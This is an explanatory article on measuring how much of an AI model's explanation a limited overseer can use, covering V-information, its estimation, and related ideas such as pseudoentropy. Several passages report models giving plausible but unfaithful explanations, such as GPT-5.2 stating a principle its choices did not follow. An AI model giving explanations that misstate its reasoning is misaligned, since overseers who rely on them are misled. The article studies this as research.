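# How much of a model's explanation a bounded overseer can use

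## What is a bounded overseer, and what can an explanation tell it?

An AI model can give explanations with its answers, such as a written rationale, a step-by-step reasoning trace, highlighted input words or a list of named concepts. The overseer is the person or automated system that reads the explanation to predict or judge the model. Every real overseer is bounded, meaning it has limited computation, skill, knowledge, reading time or access to the model. An explanation can therefore contain information that the overseer cannot extract. Several lines of research try to measure the part that a given overseer can use.

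Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader then has to predict whether GPT-4 will also say that it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. Anyone who takes the explanation at face value will predict another yes, but GPT-4 answered no.

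In this case GPT-4 is the explained model, the reader is the overseer, and the target (what the overseer tries to predict) is GPT-4's answer about pork belly, not the truth about Moroccan butchers. GPT-4's remarks about Morocco were correct but led the reader to predict the wrong answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a test of this kind with people. They called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict the robot's answer regardless of what they themselves believed.

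### Measuring information in bits

Suppose the overseer has to state a probability for each possible answer before it learns the right one. Log loss is a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the overseer gave to the right answer. For a fair coin flip, an overseer that gives each side a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit however the coin lands. If it gives heads 0.9 instead, its loss is only 0.15 bits for heads but 3.32 for tails, which averages 1.74 bits.

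No strategy can average less than 1 bit on a fair coin, and that minimum is the coin's entropy. In general, entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where Y is the target and the sum runs over its possible values. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and an overseer achieves that average by giving heads a probability of exactly 0.9.

Now a friend looks at the fair coin and reports the result. If the friend is always truthful, the overseer's loss falls from 1 bit to zero, so the report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong at random one time in ten, the loss falls to 0.47 bits, so the report carries 0.53 bits. This reduction is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where X is the report, Y is the coin's result, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains after reading the report.

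The same arithmetic applies to the Casablanca reader. Without the explanation, an even guess about pork belly has a log loss of 1 bit. If the explanation persuades the reader to put 95% on yes and the answer is no, the loss is 4.3 bits, which is 3.3 bits more than without the explanation. Mutual information can't be negative because it is an average over many cases for a reader who draws exactly the right conclusion from every message. Actual readers sometimes draw the wrong conclusion, so explanations can increase their loss even on average.

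### The encrypted message

Mutual information satisfies the data processing inequality. If t is any function applied to the message X without consulting the target Y, then I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Translating, sorting or summarising a message can lose information about the target but can't add any, because whoever holds X could already compute t(X).

The standard definition of mutual information counts everything a reader with unlimited computation could learn. That works for an engineer measuring a cable's capacity, but it misdescribes a reader with limited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted, encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. With infinite computation, the interceptor could decrypt them all, so by the standard definition the ciphertext has high mutual information with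 the plans.

Xu and colleagues give a sharper example using RSA, an encryption scheme whose public key everyone may know. With unlimited computation, one can work out the plain text from the encrypted text and the reverse, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. Decryption therefore adds no information by this standard measure. But a person, or a program built to process ordinary language, will predict far better from the plain text, and can hardly predict anything from the encrypted text.

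The theorem is still true. Its definition of information takes the best result over all prediction rules, including rules that no physical reader could finish running. Shannon (1945) separated the question of whether an enemy with unlimited time could solve a cipher from the question of how to make a solvable cipher hard to solve. In a simple substitution cipher on English text, for example, fifteen intercepted letters usually leave many possible messages, so the enemy doesn't have enough information to identify the right one. Fifty letters usually leave only one possible message, but the enemy still has to do the work of finding it.

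Explanations of AI models raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights, the numbers set by training, are by definition a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but that people can predict hardly anything from them. If someone already has the weights, a rationale that the model computes from them adds no Shannon information about its future answers. The rationale may still help that person a great deal in practice, because people can read three sentences but can't trace billions of multiplications by hand.

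### Kinds of bound

Limited computation stops the interceptor, but an overseer may also lack expertise or background knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, and the overseer has to predict whether it will say that pigs can. To do this, the overseer needs to know that pigs are omnivores. But if the model does not count pigs as omnivores, it will answer no, consistent with its explanation. An overseer who knows that pigs are omnivores will then wrongly predict yes.

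Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In their example, a model reasons that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the overseer has to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill, and the explanation does not include it.

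Even an expert has limited time to read explanations. Chen and colleagues call it inefficient and tedious for people to read one for every input. This is one reason they look for explanations that generalise, so that reading one helps people make predictions about many other inputs.

The remaining bound is access. An overseer may see a model's answer and rationale but not its weights, its internal activations or its answers to other questions. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. They take this as a sign that a model has some privileged access to itself. Extra computation cannot recover information the overseer never saw, so the data processing inequality correctly describes the situation here.

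### Information contained, usable information and realised gain

The *information contained* in an explanation is its mutual information with the target, beyond what the overseer already has, such as the question. Its *usable information* is what the best prediction rule available to the overseer could extract. The main formal definition of usable information is Xu and colleagues' V-information, where V is the set of rules the overseer could use. The *realised gain* is the improvement an actual overseer shows in a test.

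A hypothetical case shows how the information a rationale contains, the usable information and the realised gain can differ. Suppose a model always answers no to a follow-up question when its rationale implies yes, and yes when its rationale implies no. If the two answers are equally common, the rationale contains one bit of information about the answer. That bit is also usable, because "predict the opposite" is an easy rule. But a trusting reader who hasn't noticed the pattern does worse with the rationale than without it, so the realised gain is negative. If the same rationale were encrypted, it would still contain one bit, but the usable information would drop to about zero.

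The three quantities normally get smaller in the order given, provided the overseer already predicts as well as it can before it reads the explanation. A careless overseer that starts from absurd odds can improve by more than the amount of information in the explanation, simply because reading it prompts a more sensible guess.

Research on charts gives a worked example of the gap between what is on the page and what people get from it. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the participants in an experiment with an imaginary rational agent who faces the same task. In its example, someone must decide whether to salt a car park before a cold night. They lose 10 points if they salt and no frost comes, and 100 if they don't salt and it does. Frost comes on about 8% of nights, so a rational agent without a forecast never salts and loses an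 average of 7.96 points a night. A rational agent who sees a chart of the forecast with its uncertainty salts only on the riskier nights and loses an average of 5.69.

The chart is therefore worth 2.27 points to a rational agent. A participant who lost 7.5 points on average would have got about a fifth of that value from it. Because the rational agent has no limit on its computation, the 2.27 points measure the information the chart contains, converted into a payoff. A real person might be able to use less of that information.

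A test on people measures only the realised gain. In the study by Hong and Roth, participants saw a yes/no question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation. The change in accuracy is specific to those participants, explanations and follow-up questions. If accuracy had not changed, the explanations might have contained nothing relevant, or the participants might have been unable to extract the relevant information, or might have missed information they could have extracted. They might also have been guessing so well already that they had little room to improve.

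Wu and colleagues can narrow this down a little, because they compare people's choices with the true states as well as counting points. This lets them separate two losses that the total score combines, one from failing to tell informative charts apart and the other from telling them apart but then choosing badly. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), participants placed bids with the help of a data dashboard. With every visualisation, they scored below a rational agent who had never seen the dashboard. A rational agent who did see it would have scored higher still, so the dashboard did contain useful information.

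The gain from an explanation also depends on the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak automated predictors and hurt strong ones.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

People may mean different things when they call an explanation good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Simulatability*, as used here, is how well an overseer can predict the model's outputs given the explanation.

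Mayne and colleagues report an explanation that was plausible but neither faithful nor useful for prediction. They gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma about a vehicle that will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Many readers would accept that principle. But when the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle had not determined the choice, and it led all of the study's automated predictors to the wrong answer. A model's raw weights are the opposite case, since they are perfectly faithful but useless to a human who wants to predict what the model will do.

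Researchers disagree about how strongly successful prediction supports faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a human. Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring faithfulness from users' performance. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

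The heat map is a good objection to tests in which users judge whether the model's present answer is correct. It is a weaker objection to tests on a changed input, like the pork-belly question, because random words don't help the reader predict what the model will do there. Testing on a changed input also makes it harder for an explanation to score well by simply giving away the answer, a fault known as label leakage. But an explanation can still do well by naming a feature that merely tends to accompany the one the model relies on. Predictions based on that feature will be right as long as the two change together.

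The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions. These proxies can conflict. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the words the explanation highlights and checks whether the model stays confident in its answer. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those words and checks whether the model's confidence falls.

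If a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a model to call the review negative, an explanation that highlights only "dreadful" passes the first test and fails the second. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two measures, and a third they examine, can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others.

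Asking people which explanation they find better does not settle the matter either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, such judgements measure plausibility. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.012) between plausibility and correct prediction. Their raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not explain the result. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on intervening on the model's internal activations, but it urges caution because the sample was small.

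## How is the information usable by a given overseer defined and estimated?

Xu and colleagues define usable information by replacing entropy in the definition of mutual information. Entropy is the lowest average log loss that any prediction rule could reach. They instead use the lowest average log loss that a rule from a restricted set could reach, where the set contains the rules a particular overseer is able to use.

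### The predictive family

Let X be the side information, which is whatever the overseer reads, and let Y be the target. A prediction rule f takes a text x and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. Xu and colleagues write f[x](y) for the probability that the rule gives to the value y. A rule must also return probabilities when there is nothing to read, which they write as f[∅]. The set V contains the rules available to the overseer, which might be every rule that a certain statistical formula can express, or every rule that a certain neural network can compute under some setting of its weights.

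A set of rules V is a predictive family only if it meets a condition that Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*. If any rule in V can return a distribution P, V must also contain a rule that returns P whatever the overseer reads, and also when it reads nothing. This guarantees that the overseer can disregard the side information. Many machine-learning models meet the condition, since setting the weights on an input to zero makes the model ignore that input.

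The Casablanca reader lost 3.3 bits by trusting a misleading explanation. If every explanation misled in this way, and V allowed the reader only to trust it, explanations would carry −3.3 bits of "information". Optional ignorance rules out this negative value because the reader can always ignore the explanation and go back to an even guess. This makes the overseer in the theory more disciplined than some real ones, since a person who has read a persuasive account may be unable to recover the odds they would have given without it.

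### The difference of two best losses

With the family in place, the definitions are short:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

E is the average over all cases. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that rules in V can get arbitrarily close to, even if no single rule reaches it. The V-entropy, H_V(Y), is the lowest loss the overseer could achieve with nothing to read, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it could achieve after reading X. The V-information is the first minus the second, and the two terms usually come from different rules. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

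If V contains every possible rule, the best one returns the true probability of each answer given x. Any other rule has a higher loss, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the true probabilities and the rule's and is never negative. So H_V(Y|X) equals the ordinary conditional entropy, and V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose the target Y is a number and V is a much smaller family, in which every rule predicts Y with a bell curve of variance 1/2 centred on a linear function of x. The log loss in nats is then the squared error of the curve's centre plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so V-information is the drop in mean squared error. This equals Var(Y) × R², where R² is the share of the variance that the best linear regression explains.

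If the target has a variance of 4 and the best-fitting line explains three quarters of it, the V-information is 3. Xu and colleagues call this an unnormalised R² because it changes with the units. Recording the target in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the V-information by 10,000 but doesn't change R².

### An example with two coins

Two fair coin tosses give bits A and B, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Y equals 1 with probability 1/2, so its entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who sees both coins can determine Y, so the pair carries 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

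An overseer restricted to logistic regression on the raw bits computes a score s = c + w₁A + w₂B and converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that Y is 1. It can choose any c, w₁ and w₂. With no input, its best prediction is a probability of one half, so the V-entropy is 1 bit.

Seeing the coins does not help this overseer. To predict well, it needs low scores for (0,0) and (1,1), where Y is 0, and high scores for (0,1) and (1,0), where Y is 1. But the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for (0,1) and (1,0). Log loss is a convex function of the score, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so for a given total, each pair's average loss is lowest when its two scores are equal. Because the pairs have the same total, all four cases then get the same score, which is equivalent to ignoring the coins. The best loss is therefore still 1 bit, and the V-information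 is 0.

Logistic regression can still get more than half the answers right. With c = −1 and w₁ = w₂ = 2, the probability that Y is 1 falls below one half for (0,0) and above it for the rest, which is correct in every case except (1,1). There, the rule gives 95% to the wrong answer and has a loss of 4.4 bits. This raises its average loss to 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for giving each answer 50%. An overseer that only counted correct guesses would call the coins useful, so whether side information is usable can depend on how one scores the predictions.

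Next, suppose someone adds the exclusive-or as a third input, E, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Logistic regression can now put a weight of 10 on E and zero weight on the raw bits, with c set to −5. It then gives the right answer a probability of 99.3% every time, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, which is why the definition needs an infimum. That infimum is zero, so the V-information is now 1 bit.

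E is a function of A and B, so by the data processing inequality it adds no Shannon information to them. The V-information still rose from 0 to 1 because someone else carried out the step the overseer couldn't. An explanation can help a bounded overseer in the same way.

Xu and colleagues show a similar effect in short videos of handwritten digits that move by fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't be used to recover the order of the frames. When V was a neural network that predicts one frame from another, they could recover the order for frames less than nine steps apart.

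V-information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same from X to Y as from Y to X. In the coin example, suppose the overseer predicts which of the four pairs came up, using logistic regression with four possible answers. Before it sees Y, all four are equally likely and its loss is 2 bits. Seeing Y rules out two of them, which reduces the loss to 1 bit. So Y carries 1 bit of V-information about the pair, even though the pair carries none about Y. Xu and colleagues give an example from cryptography, which relies on functions that are quick to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse quickly.

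Like mutual information, V-information is zero when X and Y are independent, and it is never negative, because the best rule for an overseer who has X is at least as good as the rule that ignores X. Adding rules to V never raises either V-entropy, but the difference between them may go up or down.

The infimum in the definition credits the overseer with the best rule in V, regardless of how the overseer would find it. Suppose an opponent encrypts every message with the same secret key. "Decrypt with that key" is a short and fast program, so a family of all fast programs contains it whether or not anyone knows the key, and the messages would count as usable. To get the intuitive answer that they are not usable without the key, we have to leave that program out of V, as Xu and colleagues do when they take V to be a class of functions for processing ordinary language.

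### What an explanation adds to the question

An overseer reading an explanation normally has the question in front of it as well, and may already be able to guess the answer from that. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended V-information to cover this. With Q for the question and E for the explanation, their conditional V-information is

I_V(E→Y|Q) = H_V(Y|Q) − H_V(Y|Q,E).

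Conditional V-information is the best loss with the question alone minus the best loss with both the question and the explanation. In the two-coin example, let the question Q be the raw bits and the explanation E be their written-out exclusive-or. Logistic regression has a best loss of 1 bit with Q alone and 0 with both, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit, whereas the conditional mutual information is 0.

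The optional ignorance condition now has to hold for each input separately, so that the overseer can ignore the explanation and still use the question. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a family that fails this condition because the first layer of its neural networks has fixed random weights. That layer mixes the inputs together, so later layers can't ignore one and use the other. A network with a trainable first layer can ignore an input by setting its weights to zero. When their condition holds, conditional V-information is never negative.

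Scoring the question and the explanation separately and subtracting can undervalue an explanation that is useful only alongside the question. Hewitt and colleagues designed their measure to replace this subtraction in *probing*, where researchers train a small predictor on a language model's internal activations to see what they encode. They imagine activations that encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as "run" is. Such cases are fairly rare, so a predictor given only these activations would score below one given only the word. Subtraction then gives a negative result, although the activations contain exactly the information the word lacks. Similarly, the explanation "The usual exception applies here" is nearly useless to someone who hasn't seen the question, but may settle the answer for someone who has.

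Hewitt and colleagues tested both methods on ELMo, an early language model with one layer that represents each word on its own and two later layers that take in the context. The first method subtracted the word layer's score from each later layer's score, which gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about part of speech for the two later layers. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent decline from the second layer to the last came from the loss of information that the word layer already held.

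Conditioning on one source of information also shows whether it overlaps with another. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) studied social media posts that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Fifty potentially offensive words carried 0.490 bits about the label for BERT, a language model from Google. Given the sentiment of the post, they still carried 0.482 bits, so hardly any of their predictive power came from signalling negative sentiment.

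The natural floor for a conditional score is what the overseer can predict without the new information. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) pairs such a floor with a ceiling, which is how much can be predicted from the full input. Adding 0.1 bits is a good result for an explanation if only 0.12 bits were left to add, but a poor one if 0.9 bits were.

### Scores for single cases

V-information is an average, but a researcher may want to know which explanations helped. For this purpose Ethayarajh and colleagues defined *pointwise V-information*. Let g be the best rule in V without the side information and g′ the best rule with it. For a single case with side information x and correct answer y, the score is

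PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

The score for a single case is positive if the side information led the overseer to put more probability on the correct answer, and negative if it led to less. The V-information is the average score over all cases. To measure what an explanation adds beyond its question, one gives the question to both the rule that sees the explanation and the rule that doesn't.

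A single case can score below zero even though the average can't, because g′ is the best rule on average, not in every case. If the friend reports on a fair coin and is wrong one time in ten, the best rule puts probability 0.9 on whatever the friend reports. The score is then log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when the friend is right, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, when the friend is wrong. Weighted by how often each happens, these scores average 0.53 bits, which is the value of the report. The overseer made no mistake in the cases with negative scores, since ignoring the friend would lower its average score.

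Negative scores can also reveal faults in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lowest scores in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. "Cynthia chewed." was labelled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.51 bits, which means that BERT gave that label about one-eleventh as much probability after reading the sentence as before. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the label a likely error, since "chew" can be used without an object.

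A case's pointwise score also depends on the other cases in the collection. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "That was great!", which may be a restaurant review or a film review. The best rules for predicting labels differ between the two collections, so the same words with the same label can get different scores. Scores are also less reliable when there is little usable information. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, scores from different language models correlated at above 0.80. On CoLA, which contains less usable information, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. Sorting a few hundred explanations into helpful and harmful ones using only one model's scores would therefore be risky.

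Averaging the scores over part of a collection is useful for comparison, but the average is not the V-information of that part, because the rules were chosen to be best for the whole collection. The average can also be negative. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave BERT only the first sentence of each SNLI pair, which is useless by itself, the average was 0.032 bits for pairs where the first sentence implied the second and −0.016 bits for each of the other two classes.

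### Estimating it from data

Nobody can search a whole neural network family for its best rule, so researchers train predictors and treat them as if they were the best. For an explanation, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect cases, each with a question, an explanation and the answer to be predicted, and set some aside.
2. Train one predictor from the family on the questions and answers.
3. Train another on the questions, explanations and answers.
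4. Compute the average log loss of both on the cases set aside, and subtract the second from the first.

Ordinary classifier training already minimizes the right quantity, because its usual objective, cross-entropy, is the average log loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained two copies of the same language model, one with the text and one with an empty string in its place. Hewitt and colleagues put a vector of zeros where the extra input would go, so both predictors had the same shape. For language models, joining the texts together is enough, as in *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have based scores for written rationales on the same comparison.

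The calculation still works when the target is a passage of text rather than a label, even though a passage has a great many possible values. Zhang and colleagues average the log probability that the predictor gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct passage. The result is in bits per token, so it isn't directly comparable with bits per answer.

The held-out cases need to come from the same distribution as the training cases, because V-information is a property of a distribution. A predictor trained on explanations of easy questions may have a high loss on explanations of hard ones, even if the family contains a predictor that would use them well.

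### How far off an estimate can be

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from having a limited number of examples. Suppose that log f[x](y) lies between −B and B for every rule in V and every possible case. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

Here Î_V is the estimate from N examples, δ sets the confidence level, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the family. If each example gets a random plus or minus sign and the overseer picks the rule whose log probabilities best match the signs, R is how well they match on average. R is higher for a rich family, which can match almost any pattern of signs, than for a simple one.

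The second term is the sampling term. Setting B = 5 nats prevents any rule from giving the correct answer a probability below about 0.7%. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, and the square root is √(5.99/10,000) = 0.0245. Multiplying by 2B = 10 gives 0.245 nats, or 0.35 bits, with a confidence of at least 90%. A yes/no answer can hold at most 0.69 nats. The term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so cutting it to 0.01 nats would take about six million examples.

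The complexity term is added to this. For simple families it also shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and Xu and colleagues derive an explicit bound for linear rules with Gaussian errors. For a large neural network it could dominate the bound. In the extreme case, a family flexible enough to fit any set of labels on 10,000 different inputs would have a complexity of about 2.5 nats when B = 5, and the bound would then allow an error of 10 nats on a yes/no question.

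The theorem also does not directly cover the usual procedure. Xu and colleagues define Î_V using the lowest losses that rules in V could reach on the N examples themselves, whereas the procedure above trains predictors on some examples and computes their losses on others. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both still cite the theorem when they discuss the error in their estimates.

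Ordinary statistics are more informative for comparing two predictors that are already trained. If the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 1 bit across cases, the average difference over 10,000 new cases has a standard error of 0.01 bits. This standard error does not measure how far either predictor is from the best rule in V.

### Errors from imperfect training

Apart from sampling error, a trained predictor's loss can only be too high. Write e₀ for the excess loss of the predictor without the explanation and e₁ for the excess loss of the predictor with it. Both are zero or more. The estimate is then

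(H_V(Y|Q) + e₀) − (H_V(Y|Q,E) + e₁) = I_V(E→Y|Q) + e₀ − e₁.

The direction of the error depends on which predictor is further from its best loss. Suppose the best losses are 0.60 bits without the explanation and 0.50 with it, so the true figure is 0.10. If the excess losses are 0.01 without the explanation and 0.06 with it, the estimate is 0.05. If they are swapped, the estimate is 0.15. An explanation that adds nothing would be estimated at −0.05 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

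Explanations make the input longer and give the predictor more accidental patterns to memorise, which tends to raise e₁. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the effect of overfitting when they trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the last pass, the estimated V-information had fallen to its lowest value for all four models, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Most of the decline did not show up in accuracy because the models had begun to put less probability on the right labels long before they started to choose wrong ones.

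The estimate can also easily be too high. If the question-only predictor is undertrained, adding an explanation that merely repeats the question in simpler words may improve predictions. If the family contains a predictor that can use the original wording just as well, the explanation's conditional V-information is zero, but e₀ makes it look useful. Anyone comparing explanations therefore has reason to train the question-only predictor as carefully as the one that also receives the explanation.

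Zhang and colleagues allow for such errors by treating any estimate below 0.01 bits as zero. This works when the effect is large. For example, they gave T5, a language model from Google, only the words shared by the two sentences in each SNLI pair. These words carried 0.289 bits about the label, compared with 0.969 for the full sentences. A fixed tolerance helps less when an explanation seems to add 0.02 bits, because a slightly better training run could remove the whole effect.

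Training several times from different random starting points gives some idea of how unstable the estimate is. Across four starting points, Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.85 between BERT's pointwise scores on SNLI. However, all the runs might fall short of the best rule in the same way. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge that large language models are not guaranteed to reach the optimum, and that they assume the trained model does.

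### No one can write down V for a person

All of this requires a family V that somebody can specify and search. For a human overseer, V would have to include exactly the ways that person could turn a text into odds, given their knowledge, patience and reading speed. Nobody knows how to specify that set. An experimenter also cannot train the same person on thousands of examples twice from the same starting point, once with the explanations and once without.

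The usual substitute is a trained language model. Its family is explicit and anyone can repeat the estimate, but the result describes that family, not the person. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that four language models of broadly similar design extracted different amounts of usable information from the same sentences. Xu and colleagues report a more worrying case from fairness research, where the goal is to remove a sensitive attribute such as gender from data. They trained features that hid the attribute well from one kind of neural network, but other kinds could often still extract it. By the same reasoning, an explanation with no usable information for one language model may have plenty for a person, or vice versa.

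Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form the information takes, which has to be chosen for reasons outside the theory. When V is meant to describe an overseer, the choice is a hypothesis about that overseer and needs separate evidence.

Frey and Ethayarajh come closest to estimating V-information for people. They studied listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to see whether sellers' texts had become more informative for AI shopping agents without becoming less so for humans. They set a condition on how much human-usable information may fall, but never list the prediction rules in H, the human family. They suggest surveys or a trained model of human behaviour as stand-ins. They also assert that human learners meet the optional ignorance condition, which is doubtful for a reader who can't ignore a persuasive account.

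In their survey, each respondent read twenty listings, ten from before ChatGPT's release and ten from after, and said whether they would choose each product, which was the target. Respondents then estimated the probability that a hypothetical guesser, given the listing and a few anonymous facts about the respondent, would predict the choice correctly. Frey and Ethayarajh used that estimate as the probability in the log loss. They reasoned that H_V is the loss of the best possible predictor, and that nobody knows more about a respondent's choices than the respondent.

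Frey and Ethayarajh dropped people whose answers were often inconsistent, which left 525 respondents. The estimated change in human-usable information in the later listings was −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. Frey and Ethayarajh did not ask people how predictable they would be without a listing, because few could answer sensibly. They assumed that this predictability had stayed the same, so they could estimate the change in V-information but not its level.

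The method avoids writing down H, but it measures how predictable people believe they are, because nobody actually made the predictions. A respondent who always claimed to be 100% predictable would record a loss of zero, however erratic their choices, whereas a real guesser who claimed certainty would incur a huge loss at the first wrong guess. If people overrate their predictability to the same degree for old and new listings, the comparison may still be valid, but the figures for each period are hard to interpret as losses.

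Frey and Ethayarajh also used a proxy on the machine side of the study, collecting choices from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in place of ChatGPT. Since they could not train GPT-5-mini themselves, they trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B to predict its choices. The estimated machine-usable information rose by 0.143 bits. It also rose when they used other models for either role, so the direction of the change is more credible than its exact size.

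The remaining option is to leave V unspecified and score people's predictions with and without the explanation. Whatever V describes a person includes the rule they actually follow, so their average loss is at least H_V(Y|Q,E) with the explanation and at least H_V(Y|Q) without it. The difference between the two losses can therefore overestimate or underestimate the usable information, as it can for a badly trained network.

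## What other theories measure information under limited computation or access?

V-information works with any set of prediction rules, so someone has to choose the set V before the measure describes a particular overseer. Other theories each define information around one specific bound: computing time, the number of places an overseer can read, or what it can perceive.

### Computing time and pseudoentropy

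A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a much longer one. Suppose a generator turns 128 fair coin flips into a million bits. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the output has at most 128 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited time could distinguish the output from a million real coin flips by running the generator on every seed and checking whether the string ever comes out. Real coin flips would almost certainly match none of the outputs. But at a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about 11 trillion years.

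Cryptographers therefore define the generator by what efficient tests can detect. A test D is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Let G(s) be the output on a random seed s of k bits, and u a string of real coin flips of the same length. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every efficient D, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every power c as the seed gets longer. An equivalent condition is that no efficient predictor can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

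*Pseudoentropy* is the entropy a source seems to have to an efficient observer. In the version that comes from *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999), a source has at least m bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can tell it apart from some source with at least m bits of true entropy. Entropy here means min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value (*Computational Notions of Quantum Min-Entropy*, 2017). The generator's output has at most 128 bits of true entropy but a million bits of pseudoentropy.

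The computer scientist Andrew Yao had already proposed a different definition in 1982, based on how far an observer can compress a source when compression and decompression must both be efficient. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) adds another, based on how unpredictable the source is. These definitions need not agree when computation is limited, and *Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports that researchers have found a difference between Yao's definition and that of Håstad and colleagues. How random a source seems can therefore depend on whether the observer is trying to compress it or recognise it.

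Håstad and colleagues proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are quick to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptography relies on them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the million bits of pseudoentropy depend on an unproven assumption.

Suppose an overseer has to predict the generator's output and receives the seed as its explanation. The seed carries at most 128 bits of Shannon information about the output. But an efficient overseer's loss is about a million bits without the seed and zero with it, because the seed lets it run the generator itself. If V is the set of efficient programs, the V-information is therefore about a million bits. Usable information is normally smaller than Shannon information, but here it is thousands of times larger, because without the seed the overseer would need a search it could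 never complete.

### Structure and noise in epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a time-limited observer can learn from data and what still looks random to it. A long string of coin flips and the output of a pseudorandom generator both look random to such an observer, and neither has any pattern for it to learn. A large collection of English text is also partly unpredictable, but the observer can learn a great deal from it.

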